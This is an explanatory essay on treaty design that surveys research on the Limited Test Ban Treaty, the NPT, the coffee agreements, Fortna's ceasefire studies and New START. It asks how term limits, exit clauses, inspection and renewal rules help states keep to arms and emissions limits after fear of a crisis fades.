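# Treaty design features that help restraint outlast the crisis that produced it

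## Why restraint fades after a crisis, and what a treaty can change

States sometimes promise one another to hold back from building, testing, using or emitting something they otherwise could. They have made such promises about nuclear tests, anti-missile defences, land mines and gases that damage the ozone layer. Restraint here means what states actually do, and its durability is how long they keep doing it, whether or not the treaty is still in force. A party (a state bound by the treaty) can cheat while the treaty is in force, and two rivals can keep observing its limits after it has lapsed.

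Governments often agree to restraint soon after a crisis. In October 1962, the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. In August 1963, they and Britain signed the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which ended their above-ground testing. But fear fades, while most of the reasons for wanting what a treaty forbids remain. Drafters can't control how long a government stays frightened, but they can choose how long the treaty runs, how a party may leave, who inspects, what staff the treaty has, when the parties reopen the limits and what else depends on compliance. Anyone drafting a limit on advanced AI would face the same choices.

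### How urgency rises and decays

In ordinary times, governments usually put other business ahead of a proposed limit. Cuba drew little public concern in the United States before the missile crisis. Smith (2003) found that from January 1959 until 1961, typically fewer than 5 percent of Americans named it the country's most important problem. A crisis makes the danger concrete and draws public attention. It also lets leaders take steps they could not have defended a year earlier, such as overruling a military service or letting foreign inspectors in. The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones describe American policymaking in general as long stretches of near-stability broken by bursts in which crises require a quick response. A treaty needs such a burst in several capitals at about the same time, so the openings are presumably rarer and shorter than for domestic laws.

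The economist Anthony Downs gave the classic account of how the opportunity for action closes. *Up and down with ecology* (1972) proposed an "issue-attention cycle" for American domestic problems. A problem exists for some time with little notice. The public then discovers it with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it. Next, people realise what progress will require, interest declines, and the problem enters a long period of low attention. Downs observed that the problem fades from view "though still largely unresolved", which matters for treaties because the danger can remain after the public has lost interest.

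Fear, attention and the willingness to pay fade for different reasons. Fear fades because nothing happens, and if a treaty works, nothing happens, so its success looks like evidence that there was little to worry about. Signing a treaty also calms people. Studio C Chicago's *Paul Boyer* quotes the historian on the years after the test ban, when he thought millions of Americans came to feel the nuclear issue was "under control", while Vietnam and Watergate took over the news. The full title of Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* dates that apathy from 1963 to 1980. Meanwhile, the number of weapons kept growing. Foreign Policy In Focus' *When the Left Turned Its Back on Nuclear Disarmament* reproduces a passage in which Boyer considers whether the complacency was justified because the threat had shrunk, and calls that only the "most reassuring" answer. The treaty seems to have helped make the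 public complacent, which is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes a treaty will sustain support for its own cause.

A state's willingness to accept limits depends on who is in office and who is complaining. The leaders who lived through the crisis retire, and their successors inherit the limits. Those who lose from them, such as a weapons laboratory or a chemical firm, know precisely what they have lost, while the beneficiaries never see the event they were spared. The weapon or cheap chemical that a state gives up is worth as much ten years later as on the day of signature, and often more, because the technology has improved or a rival outside the treaty has acquired it.

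Government activity can stay above its pre-crisis level after public concern fades. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's idea on 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade, which fell during the peak of public concern or just after it. In defence, they counted 13 changes in 1933–39, 250 in the 1940s, 81 in the 1950s and 29 in the 1960s. Across the areas where they could compare the two sides of a peak, activity was on average 66 percent higher afterwards than before. They argue that the surge leaves behind agencies that "will not automatically self-destruct when costs become apparent or interest declines". These agencies have staff, budgets and clients who have something to lose. The count is rough because it covers one country,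 treats a renamed bureau and a new department alike, and spans the Second World War. It still suggests that urgency falls only so far, and that organisations set up at the peak have something to do with where it settles.

### How treaties come into force

Part of the crisis has passed before a treaty binds any state. Negotiators must first agree on the text, and states then sign it. For most important treaties, signing does not yet commit a state to the limits. That happens when the state ratifies the treaty, or formally consents to it, which in many countries requires a vote of the legislature. The treaty enters into force when the conditions in its text are met, typically ratification by a set number of states or by certain named states.

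The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969, sets general rules for treaties between states and fills gaps where a treaty's text is silent. Unless the negotiating states agree otherwise, a treaty enters into force only once all of them have consented to it. Until then, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. Negotiators can also agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, but by default any state can end this for itself by announcing that it will not become a party.

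These waiting rules matter a good deal when urgency is short-lived. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which cannot enter into force until particular states join, dates from September 1996. Sixteen years later, *Terminating Treaties*, by the international lawyer Laurence Helfer (2012), still listed it as not in force. Requiring every important state to join before the limits apply may produce a stronger treaty, but the last signatures then have to come from governments that are no longer afraid.

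### How treaties end

A treaty ends most tidily when it has a fixed term and expires on a set date unless the parties renew it. Helfer reports that two-thirds of a random sample of 146 treaties had a finite duration, so a fixed term is normal and not a sign of a half-hearted agreement.

A party may also withdraw under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, either in the way the treaty allows or at any time if all the parties agree. Most withdrawal clauses require advance notice, and the leaving state remains fully bound until the notice period ends. Withdrawal ends a treaty between two states, but a treaty among many normally continues for the remaining parties.

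Article 56 covers treaties that have no provision on ending or leaving. A party may leave such a treaty only if the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. The British lawyer Humphrey Waldock, reporting to the UN commission that prepared the Convention, had proposed a list of treaties, including disarmament treaties, that would continue indefinitely if they had no exit provision. The commission's members disagreed about the list, and the drafters settled for the vaguer formula. That vagueness matters for arms control because, in another sample that Helfer cites, more than half of the security agreements had no exit clause, compared with 40 percent of treaties overall. Whether Article 56 binds states that never joined the Convention is also open to dispute.

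Leaving out an exit clause may not keep states in a treaty. When North Korea announced in 1997 that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty without an exit clause, the UN Secretary-General answered that it needed the consent of every other party. Denmark refused. In 2000 North Korea submitted an overdue report under the treaty, apparently accepting that it was still bound. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, describes other states that left organizations without an exit clause: Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s. All of them came back within a few years, and states in this position often paid part of the dues they had missed. Helfer concludes that a state under enough pressure will leave whatever the rule is, and that barring exit may not be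 the best way to sustain cooperation. But the states that came back had given up little more than membership. A state that left a weapons treaty and worked on the banned weapon might not return, and if it did, it would already have made some of the progress the treaty was meant to prevent.

Under Article 60, one party's breach can release the others only if it is material, meaning that the state has repudiated the treaty without legal grounds or violated a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured side may then end or suspend the treaty. In a larger one, the other parties may do so if they are unanimous, and a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. In treaties where one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, such as disarmament treaties, where a single secret arsenal affects everyone's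 security, any of the others may suspend its own obligations. This rule is fair, but it also means that one violation can lawfully lead every other party to stop complying.

Suspension is milder than termination. It releases the states concerned from performing the treaty for a time, during which they must not do anything that would obstruct its resumption. Termination releases them from all further performance, but leaves intact the rights and legal situations the treaty had already created.

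A government cannot use Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances, to leave a treaty just because it no longer fears the crisis that produced it. The article applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed. A state also cannot plead a change that its own breach caused. Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes the rule as well established in customary law but available only in exceptional circumstances, as the International Court of Justice has read it. Losing the fear does not change the extent of a government's obligations, so a state that wants to leave for that reason has to use the withdrawal clause or breach the treaty.

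A state can also remain in a treaty but neglect it. Parties stop filing reports, send junior officials to meetings and underfund inspections, all while the text remains in force. Lawyers use the term desuetude for a treaty that ends through disuse, but parties can stop complying long before anyone would consider the treaty dead. Among 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the UN, Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, and only 191 of the agreements, or 3.5 percent, had ever lost a party in this way. That low rate is less reassuring than it looks because it covers only formal withdrawals. It does not show how many of the remaining parties were still keeping their promises, or whether any clause deserves the credit for those that were.

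### A model of staying and leaving

A toy calculation helps to sort out what a drafter can affect. The numbers below are invented for illustration and come from no treaty. Suppose that a state stays in as long as

$$D(t) + B + C \ge G$$

where $D(t)$ is the danger it believes it avoids by staying, $t$ years after the crisis; $B$ is the value of other benefits linked to membership; $C$ is the cost of leaving; and $G$ is the gain from being free of the limits. Let perceived danger start at 10 and halve every three years, so that $D(t) = 10 \times 2^{-t/3}$, and let $G$ be 4 throughout.

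With no linked benefits or exit costs, the state leaves when perceived danger has fallen to 4, which happens after about four years. Adding to $B$ or $C$ postpones the day, and each unit buys more time than the last:

| Linked benefits plus exit costs ($B + C$) | The state leaves after |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 4 years |
| 1 | about 5 years |
| 2 | about 7 years |
| 3 | about 10 years |
| 4 or more | never |

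In the last row, at 4, the state would stay even if it had forgotten the crisis entirely, because something else has replaced the original motive. Strengthening or prolonging the fear, on its own, only delays departure. Doubling the initial alarm from 10 to 20 adds one halving, so the state leaves after seven years instead of four. Making memory last twice as long, with a halving every six years, keeps the state in for about eight. A long notice period also only delays departure, by its own length. These delays may still be useful, since a new scare can arrive or other supports can grow before the state leaves.

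The evidence from Peters and Hogwood suggests one change to the model. If standing organisations keep perceived danger from falling below 2, so that only the other 8 units decay, a state with no other reason to stay leaves after six years, and one with 2 units of linked benefits or exit costs never leaves. Slowing the decay can therefore reduce how much of the original motive a treaty has to replace, and vice versa.

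"Never" also depends on the assumption that $G$ stays constant. If the gain from leaving grows by half a unit a year, as it might with a fast-improving technology, the state with 4 units of support leaves after about five and a half years. The model also treats a government as a single decision-maker weighing gains and losses. It leaves out cheating, neglect and the behavior of the other parties, although the danger that one state avoids by staying depends heavily on whether its rivals stay too.

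The six families of design features act on different terms:

- Term and exit rules raise the cost of leaving, $C$, or put waiting time between the wish to leave and release from the limits.
- Inspection and the destruction of existing stocks reduce $G$, since a state that must rebuild in view of its rivals gains less from leaving, and gains it later.
- A standing body slows the decay of $D$ by employing people to measure the danger and report on it.
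- Scheduled revision keeps $G$ from growing, by letting the parties change a limit that no longer fits instead of abandoning it.
- Linked benefits and penalties raise $B$, or raise $C$ where the other parties can make a departing state pay, for instance in trade.
- Support at home raises $C$ for the politicians who would have to take the decision, because an industry or agency that gains from the treaty will fight them over it.

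States use some of these features much more than others. In the random sample behind Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law*, a study of how treaties differ in design, the typical agreement has a finite term and a withdrawal clause, just over half provide for any monitoring, and the average one creates no intergovernmental body. One reason withdrawal clauses are so common is that governments consider the exit terms before they sign. Helfer argues that easy exit encourages more states to join and may let them accept deeper commitments, but also makes each state warier of investing in an agreement that others can leave. If leaving is too hard, states may reach no agreement at all, or one that they widely violate once compliance proves more burdensome than they expected.

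## How to tell whether a feature caused a treaty to last

Governments choose the clauses of their own treaties, so it is hard to tell from the historical record whether a particular clause made a treaty last. A treaty with inspectors may outlast one without them because inspection works, or because only governments that already meant to comply would let inspectors in. To judge a feature, a reader has to decide what counts as lasting and then work out what would have happened without the feature.

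### What counts as lasting

Whether a treaty stays in force is easiest to measure, because governments register treaties and announce withdrawals. Compliance needs separate evidence, and it means little unless the treaty's limits have depth, the extent to which they change what states would otherwise have done. Cooperation can also continue in another form, such as a successor agreement.

These outcomes often come apart:

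| Treaty | In force? | Compliance | Depth | Continued in another form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellogg–Briand Pact (1928), in which states renounced war as a tool of policy | Yes | Poor: Germany, Italy and Japan were parties | Great, on paper | The UN Charter's ban on force followed in 1945 |
| Seabed treaty (1971), against placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | Yes | Good, as far as anyone knows | Slight: no government seems to have wanted such weapons much | It has needed no successor |
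| Interim Agreement (1972) on US and Soviet missile launchers | No, its five-year term ran out in 1977 | Largely good | Moderate: it froze launchers but let both sides add warheads | Both sides kept observing it while they negotiated a replacement |

A study that counted only texts in force would score the 1928 pact as a success and the 1972 agreement as a failure. Restraint lasts only if states keep complying with limits that meaningfully constrain them, whichever text sets those limits.

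Depth can also change while the text stays the same. Suppose a treaty caps each side at 100 missiles. Just after a crisis, a frightened government might have stopped at 110 without any treaty, so the cap makes it give up 10 missiles. Ten years later the same government might want 300, and the cap makes it give up 200. Perfect compliance in the early years is weak evidence that any feature of the treaty worked, because fear alone could account for most of it.

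### The sceptics

Realists, the scholars who explain what states do mainly by power and security, doubt that design matters much. John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that because no world government can protect states from their rivals, each has to worry about its relative strength. Great powers write rules for cooperation when the rules suit them, and keep them only while that remains true. On this view, institutions reflect the distribution of power and have almost no independent effect on behaviour. Mearsheimer's leading example is NATO, which he treats as a product of the balance between the two superpowers. He credits that balance with keeping Europe at peace during the Cold War.

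The same reasoning applies to a weapons treaty. Two states accept inspection because neither expects to gain from the banned weapon. Once one of them expects to gain, it expels the inspectors. Someone comparing treaties would find that inspected ones last longer and would credit the inspectors, though the states' interests caused the result. In the model of staying and leaving above, a realist would expect changes in $G$, the gain from being free of the limits, to outweigh anything a drafter can add to $B$ or $C$.

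The realist objection that treaties last because they suit powerful states can be tested only if realists can identify a state's interests without looking at whether it stayed in the treaty. If they infer from a treaty's survival that it suited the powerful, no evidence could count against the theory. A testable version predicts that two agreements between states with similar power and interests will last about equally long, whatever their clauses.

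Interests may not stay fixed either. Jervis and Nau argue that institutions can change the actors and their incentives, so it is not enough to call institutions "sticky", as if they only held their shape for a while under outside pressure. Habit is one way this can happen, and they consider it weak where vital interests are concerned but still worth taking into account. They add that standard comparisons miss such feedback. If years of inspection reduced the parties' hostility, a researcher who compares two treaties while holding hostility constant may leave out part of what the treaty achieved.

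The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom responded to the "managerial school" in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). (This Downs is not the economist who described the issue-attention cycle.) Managerialists such as Abram and Antonia Chayes had observed that states mostly keep their treaties although violations are rarely punished. They concluded that violations usually come from unclear rules or a lack of capacity, and that treaties should rely on clarification and help more than on sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that compliance was high, but asked whether states comply with whatever they sign or mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

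They argue that deeper limits make cheating more tempting. If two states each keep 1,000 missiles, ten hidden ones make little difference, but if both have promised to keep none, ten hidden ones could decide a war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would gain 1 by cheating on a shallow limit and lose 2 if the treaty collapsed. It complies without any threat of punishment. Under a deeper limit, the gain from cheating might be 10 and the loss from collapse 6, so the other parties have to add a penalty greater than 4. States that can't arrange such a penalty will settle for the shallow limit. A researcher who studies existing treaties will then see high compliance and little punishment, and may wrongly conclude that a deep treaty wouldn't need punishment either.

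Rare punishment doesn't prove that a well-kept treaty is shallow, since the threat of punishment may have deterred violations. Depth is also hard to measure, because it depends on a guess about what states would have done without the treaty. Still, anyone who cites a high compliance rate in favour of a clause should give some evidence that the parties wanted to do what the treaty forbade.

### The selection effect

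The selection effect is the error of crediting a treaty feature with durability that came from the kind of states that chose it. The best-known dispute about it concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. The article commits a member not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports, and not to run several exchange rates at once, unless the Fund approves. Members could put off this commitment under transitional rules, and many did so for decades, so researchers can compare governments that had accepted the article with those that had not.

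Beth Simmons made that comparison in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000). After allowing for economic conditions, she found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to restrict payments. She argued that breaking a public legal promise damages a government's reputation, and damages it more when other countries in its region are keeping their promises.

Jana von Stein objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the International Monetary Fund encouraged members to remove their payment restrictions before they accepted Article VIII. The governments that accepted might therefore have been those that would have complied anyway. In a hypothetical group of 100 governments, 50 are determined to keep payments unrestricted and do so 90 percent of the time, the other 50 do so 30 percent of the time, and accepting the article changes neither rate. If 40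 of the determined governments accept and only 10 of the others do, those that accept keep payments unrestricted 78 percent of the time and the rest 42 percent. That gap of 36 percentage points comes entirely from which governments accepted, but it could be mistaken for an effect of the treaty.

Economic statistics don't show which governments were determined, so researchers can't eliminate the gap by comparing determined signatories with determined non-signatories. Von Stein therefore used a statistical model that estimates the decision to sign and the later behaviour together, and allows hidden causes to affect both. With that correction, she found that the legal commitment did little on its own to constrain governments.

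Simmons and Daniel Hopkins responded to von Stein in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They pointed out that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening does not rule out an effect. They also objected that von Stein's model relied on strong assumptions about the hidden causes. They instead used matching, which pairs each signatory with a non-signatory that looked similar beforehand, and still found an effect of Article VIII. Neither argument is decisive. Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure, so von Stein's main worry remains. Her correction, however, is reliable only if its assumptions about unmeasured factors are right.

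The problem is worse for individual clauses, because states choose the clauses as well as whether to join, and the error can go in either direction. Strict inspection looks more effective than it is if trusting states accept it because they have nothing to hide, and less effective if distrustful states insist on it because they fear being cheated.

### Fortna's study of ceasefires

In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna addressed both the realists and the selection problem. She studied peace after wars between states that ended from 1946 to 1997. Some ceasefires collapse within days and others hold indefinitely. Fortna notes that one ceasefire in the Arab-Israeli war failed within three months in 1948, while the next lasted for years. Peace has often broken down between India and Pakistan but has held between the two Koreas, which remain hostile.

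Fortna argued that the terms of a ceasefire can help in three ways: by changing what each side gains from attacking, by reducing uncertainty about the other side's intentions, and by managing accidents before they escalate. Most of the measures she tested work in more than one of these ways. A demilitarized zone keeps patrols from running into each other, and an army that enters it reveals its intentions. An outside power's guarantee makes an attack less worthwhile. Peacekeepers watch both sides and can report who fired first. A joint commission gives officers somewhere to take a complaint. Her *Building a Better Cease-Fire* explains that this offers a government a choice other than hitting back or looking weak.

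To test the argument she used hazard analysis, a method for studying how long things last. The hazard is the chance that something ends in a given period, provided that it has survived until then. If 20 of 100 ceasefires fail in the first year, the hazard for that year is 20 percent. If 8 of the remaining 80 fail in the second, the hazard has fallen to 10 percent. A common form of the model is

$$h(t) = h_0(t) \times e^{\beta x}$$

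where $h_0(t)$ is the baseline hazard after $t$ years, $x$ is 1 if the agreement has a certain feature and 0 if it does not, and $\beta$ is the effect that the researcher estimates. If $e^{\beta}$ comes out at 0.5, the feature halves the hazard every year. In the example, the yearly hazards would drop to 10 and 5 percent, and about 86 percent of ceasefires would survive two years instead of 72 percent.

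Hazard analysis can also include cases that have not ended. The Korean armistice was still holding at the end of the 1990s, so its final length was unknown. Leaving it out would discard one of the most durable cases, and recording it as finished would be false. Hazard analysis counts the years it has survived without assuming when it will end. Researchers have since used the method to study the survival of 150 international organizations and to compare American treaties with executive agreements, which a president can conclude without the Senate.

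Adding variables to a statistical model lets a researcher hold other influences constant. Fortna controlled for how decisive the victory was, how much the war had cost, the two sides' relative capabilities, and other conditions that affect the prospects for peace. A badly defeated side can't easily resume a war, so peace after a decisive victory may last without any help from the agreement. With these controls, stronger agreements were associated with longer peace. Demilitarized zones, explicit outside guarantees, peacekeeping and joint commissions all affected its duration. This counts against the realist prediction that clauses make no difference between states with similar power and interests, even among recent enemies, where that prediction should be most likely to hold.

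In a later summary of her research, Fortna also reports that ceasefires that specify what each side may do last longer than vague ones. Her example of a vague one is a 72-hour truce in Gaza that collapsed in under two hours. It required forces to "remain in place", which Israel apparently read as allowing it to keep destroying tunnels and Hamas presumably read as barring any further advance. Formally signed agreements between states also last longer than tacit ones, though she describes the benefit of signing as marginal.

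### Hard cases and easy cases

Fortna's result would mean little if enemies wrote strong agreements mainly when peace was going to last anyway. In her book *Peace Time*, Fortna (2018) therefore examined whether strong agreements appear in the easiest cases or the hardest. She found that states usually put more effort into keeping the peace where it is hardest to keep.

That pattern makes a simple comparison understate the value of strong agreements. Suppose there are 50 hard cases and 50 easy ones. Hard cases collapse 60 percent of the time under a weak agreement and 40 percent under a strong one, while easy cases collapse 20 percent of the time under a weak agreement and 10 percent under a strong one. If 40 of the hard cases and only 10 of the easy ones have strong agreements, 34 percent of strong agreements collapse, compared with 28 percent of weak ones, even though strong agreements help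 in both groups. A drug given mostly to the sickest patients can look less effective than it is for the same reason. Because Fortna found a benefit despite this tendency, the usual suspicion that selection explains the benefit is much weaker.

Accounting for how hard each peace would be to keep does not remove all of the bias, because Fortna could judge difficulty only from things she could observe, such as the history of conflict and the outcome of the war. Two pairs of enemies can look alike on all of these and still differ in how much their leaders want to stop fighting. The pair that wants it more may both sign the stronger agreement and keep the peace longer. The effects of individual measures are also hard to separate, because wars between states are fairly rare and the measures tend to be used together. Peacekeepers, for example, often patrol a demilitarized zone. The evidence for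 strong agreements as a whole is therefore firmer than for any one measure.

Research on civil wars gives another reason for caution. *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war ceasefire agreements?* used similar methods and found that agreements with more provisions for flexibility were more likely to be violated. Outside enforcement seemed to reduce violations, but the effect disappeared once the analysis controlled for flexibility. A measure can therefore appear to work because of other features of the agreements that include it. The two bodies of research also count different failures, since a violation can occur without a return to war. Their settings differ too, because armed groups in a civil war may not expect to deal with one another again.

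### From ceasefires to arms and emissions

The ceasefire evidence suggests that what enemies write into an agreement can affect how long they keep it, even if they distrust each other and no court can enforce it. Fortna's reasons apply to arms agreements too. A government may build a weapon because it wrongly believes a rival is building one, just as an army may fire because it mistakes a patrol for an attack.

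The effect sizes found for ceasefires probably do not carry over to arms limits. Everyone notices when a war resumes, but a party can break an arms limit for years in a closed laboratory. Fighting also harms both sides from the first day, whereas secret building may do the cheater little harm until someone finds out. Technology can make a forbidden weapon more attractive every year, and few ceasefires face an equivalent pressure. A return to war can also become less likely with each quiet year, whereas a weapons limit may become more likely to fail as quiet years weaken the fear that justified it.

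Evidence from ceasefires is even less useful for working out how to hold together an agreement to limit emissions. A ceasefire usually binds two sides that can strike back at each other, while an emission limit binds many countries, each of which would like the others to bear the cost. None of them can retaliate by polluting without harming itself and everyone else.

### Checks to apply

The most useful comparisons are between treaties that address similar problems but differ in one feature, and such pairs are rare. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has one, but the chemical convention also followed the end of the Cold War, and chemical plants are easier to inspect than biological laboratories. Two treaties may also share a label but differ in practice, and a researcher who grouped them by that label would learn little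 about either. Good Authority points out that the "buffer zones" in a Gaza ceasefire were to be occupied by Israeli forces, so they would not separate the two sides as a demilitarized zone does.

Timing gives a second line of evidence, because a feature's effect becomes clear only after urgency has fallen. Polls, budgets and changes of government can help to date when this happened. If states comply until then and stop soon afterwards, fear was probably the reason they complied. If they continue, either something other than fear now keeps them complying, or they never wanted what the treaty forbids.

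To tell those two apart, a reader has to ask what the parties would have done without the treaty. Useful evidence includes military plans from before the treaty, the actions of similar states that stayed outside it, and what the parties did in areas it left open. France and China stayed outside the Limited Test Ban Treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Some nuclear powers therefore still wanted such tests, although these two had younger programmes than the parties did. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for more than a quarter of a century. The treaty may have greatly changed where they tested, and therefore radioactive fallout, while leaving them largely free to develop new weapons.

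## Choosing the term and the exit rules

Treaties expire and parties withdraw on known dates, so the record on term and exit clauses is clearer than on most other features. A drafter must decide how long the treaty runs, who must act for it to continue, whether a party needs a reason to leave, how much notice it must give, and what it still owes after leaving.

### Fixed term or unlimited duration

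Most agreements have a fixed term, including just over half of environmental ones and more than 80 percent of economic ones, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of Koremenos's book. Yet an unlimited treaty seems the obvious choice if the worry is that governments will forget why they signed, because they never have an occasion to let it lapse.

*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) argued that a fixed term can make a promise more reliable. A government that signs an agreement often can't predict how prices, technology or politics will change what it gains from it. If the terms are permanent, a state that does badly under them has to accept them, break them or leave, and a state that foresees this may never sign. If the terms last five years, a state that does badly can wait for the next negotiation.

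Her evidence comes from a random sample of 234 agreements in the UN's treaty collection. One team judged how unpredictable each agreement's setting was, and a separate team recorded its clauses. About 60 percent of the agreements dealt with highly unpredictable matters, and these were more likely than the others to have a fixed term.

Koremenos's main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African countries, whose production was growing fast, wanted the shares to remain adjustable. A limited term settled the dispute because each side could accept the 1962 quotas until the next negotiation. The members redistributed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent under the first agreement to 30.8 percent under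 the last.

Koremenos cited this history to criticize Julian Nyarko's comparison of American treaties with executive agreements. Nyarko counted an agreement as over once it dropped off the official list of treaties in force. By that measure the coffee agreements ended repeatedly, even though the cooperation lasted about 25 years. Koremenos added that the coffee agreements arguably had more depth than the UN convention against racial discrimination, even though they had end dates and the convention has none.

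The sample shows that governments choose fixed terms when the future is hard to predict, but not that fixed terms make cooperation last longer. The selection effect applies here as much as it does to inspections. The end of the coffee agreements can also be read in more than one way. The United States, the largest importer, helped to enforce quotas that made its own coffee more expensive because it feared that unstable prices would ruin its Latin American neighbours and lose it allies in the Cold War. In July 1989 the members, unable to agree on new quotas, suspended the old ones, and the price of coffee fell steeply. Koremenos counts the end of the scheme as a success because Latin American economies had diversified and the Cold War was won, though the growers who faced the lower prices would presumably have disagreed. The scheme is a warning for treaties made out of fear, because it survived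 several renegotiations while its most powerful member was worried and failed at the one that came as the worry was ending.

How often the parties need to renegotiate depends on what they are uncertain about. Harvests and prices keep changing, so a coffee agreement needs a series of short terms. In other cases the parties mainly need to learn from experience how an agreement divides the gains. Koremenos modelled this in an earlier article, *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, in which states renegotiate after they have learned how the agreement works. If they have learned most of what they need after some years, a single trial period followed by a permanent treaty makes more sense than a series of short terms.

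The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), which bars all but five of its parties from having nuclear weapons, began with a term of 25 years. Several governments without nuclear weapons had objected to an unlimited commitment in a field changing so quickly. *Networked Nonproliferation*, a book on the treaty, quotes the Italian delegate Roberto Caracciolo's warning that an "iron corset" around future generations might burst.

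### Who must act for the treaty to continue

The length of a fixed term often matters less than what happens if nobody acts when it ends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states must decide whether to continue a treaty. Each independently has a 0.6 chance of wanting to continue, a 0.3 chance of being indifferent and doing nothing, and a 0.1 chance of wanting out. An unlimited treaty survives if neither state wants out, so its chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If both states must actively renew the treaty, the chance falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The difference of 0.45 consists entirely of cases in which neither government wants to leave.

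The default matters more as fear fades. If half of the governments that wanted to continue become indifferent, each state has a 0.3 chance of wanting to continue, a 0.6 chance of being indifferent and a 0.1 chance of wanting to leave. The unlimited treaty still has a 0.81 chance of surviving, while the chance for the one that needs renewal drops to 0.09.

Real governments are less passive and less independent than those in the example. A keen party can lobby an indifferent one, and the same event can turn several governments against a treaty at once. The example also leaves out a government that wants the treaty but refuses to renew it in the hope of better terms. If the treaty requires active renewal, such a government can use the deadline to bargain.

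A fixed term can avoid much of this risk if the treaty renews automatically. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim 2024) codes the exit clauses of 2,536 treaties that protect foreign investors. In some, a party can end the treaty only during a set window, and the treaty renews if the party misses it.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, ran until the end of 1936 and would continue after that unless a party gave two years' notice. Notice from one party would end the treaty for all five, because no navy wanted to be bound by ratios that a rival had abandoned. This let the least satisfied party decide how long the treaty lasted. Japan, which resented its smaller allowance, gave notice on 29 December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later.

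The NPT let a majority of its parties decide for all of them how long it would last. Article X required a conference, 25 years after the treaty entered into force, to choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. Immediate termination was not an option. In May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. Many states without nuclear weapons had wanted to keep renewals as leverage over the nuclear powers, which had promised to pursue disarmament, but they gave this up in return for a set of disarmament principles, a stronger review process and a resolution on the Middle East. The treaty now continues without further agreement among its parties, an advantage given that its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without consensus, as the German research institute SWP (2026) notes.

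### New START

New START, the last treaty to limit the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, had a term of ten years. Under Article XIV, both governments could agree to extend it once, by up to five years. The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether or not they were in use. Inspectors could visit at short notice and count the warheads on a missile.

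The extension nearly failed. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) recounts that the first Trump administration balked at it in 2020 and tried to bring China into three-way talks instead. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the administration then offered a short extension if Russia accepted a warhead freeze and new verification measures, and Russia refused. Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, and he and Vladimir Putin agreed on the full five years on 3 February, two days before the treaty would have lapsed. The survival of the limits had therefore depended on an election in one of the two countries. In terms of the example above, the Trump administration was closer to a government holding out for more than to an indifferent one.

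The inspections did not last as long as the treaty. The two sides paused them by agreement in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty. It halted inspections and data exchanges, and the United States responded by withholding information of its own. Putin demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that future talks include Britain and France. But he did not use the withdrawal clause, which would have freed Russia from the treaty after three months, and he promised to keep to the main limits.

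Russia seems largely to have kept to the treaty's limits. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. It also had high confidence that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the limits. Without inspectors, American analysts had to rely on satellites and other intelligence, which are better at counting launchers than at counting the warheads inside a missile. Staying near the limits also doesn't prove that the treaty was holding Russia back, since it may not have wanted a larger force in those years. But the Federation of American Scientists points out that both countries had planned how to modernise their forces on the assumption that neither would exceed the treaty's numbers, and that both could have deployed more warheads relatively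 quickly.

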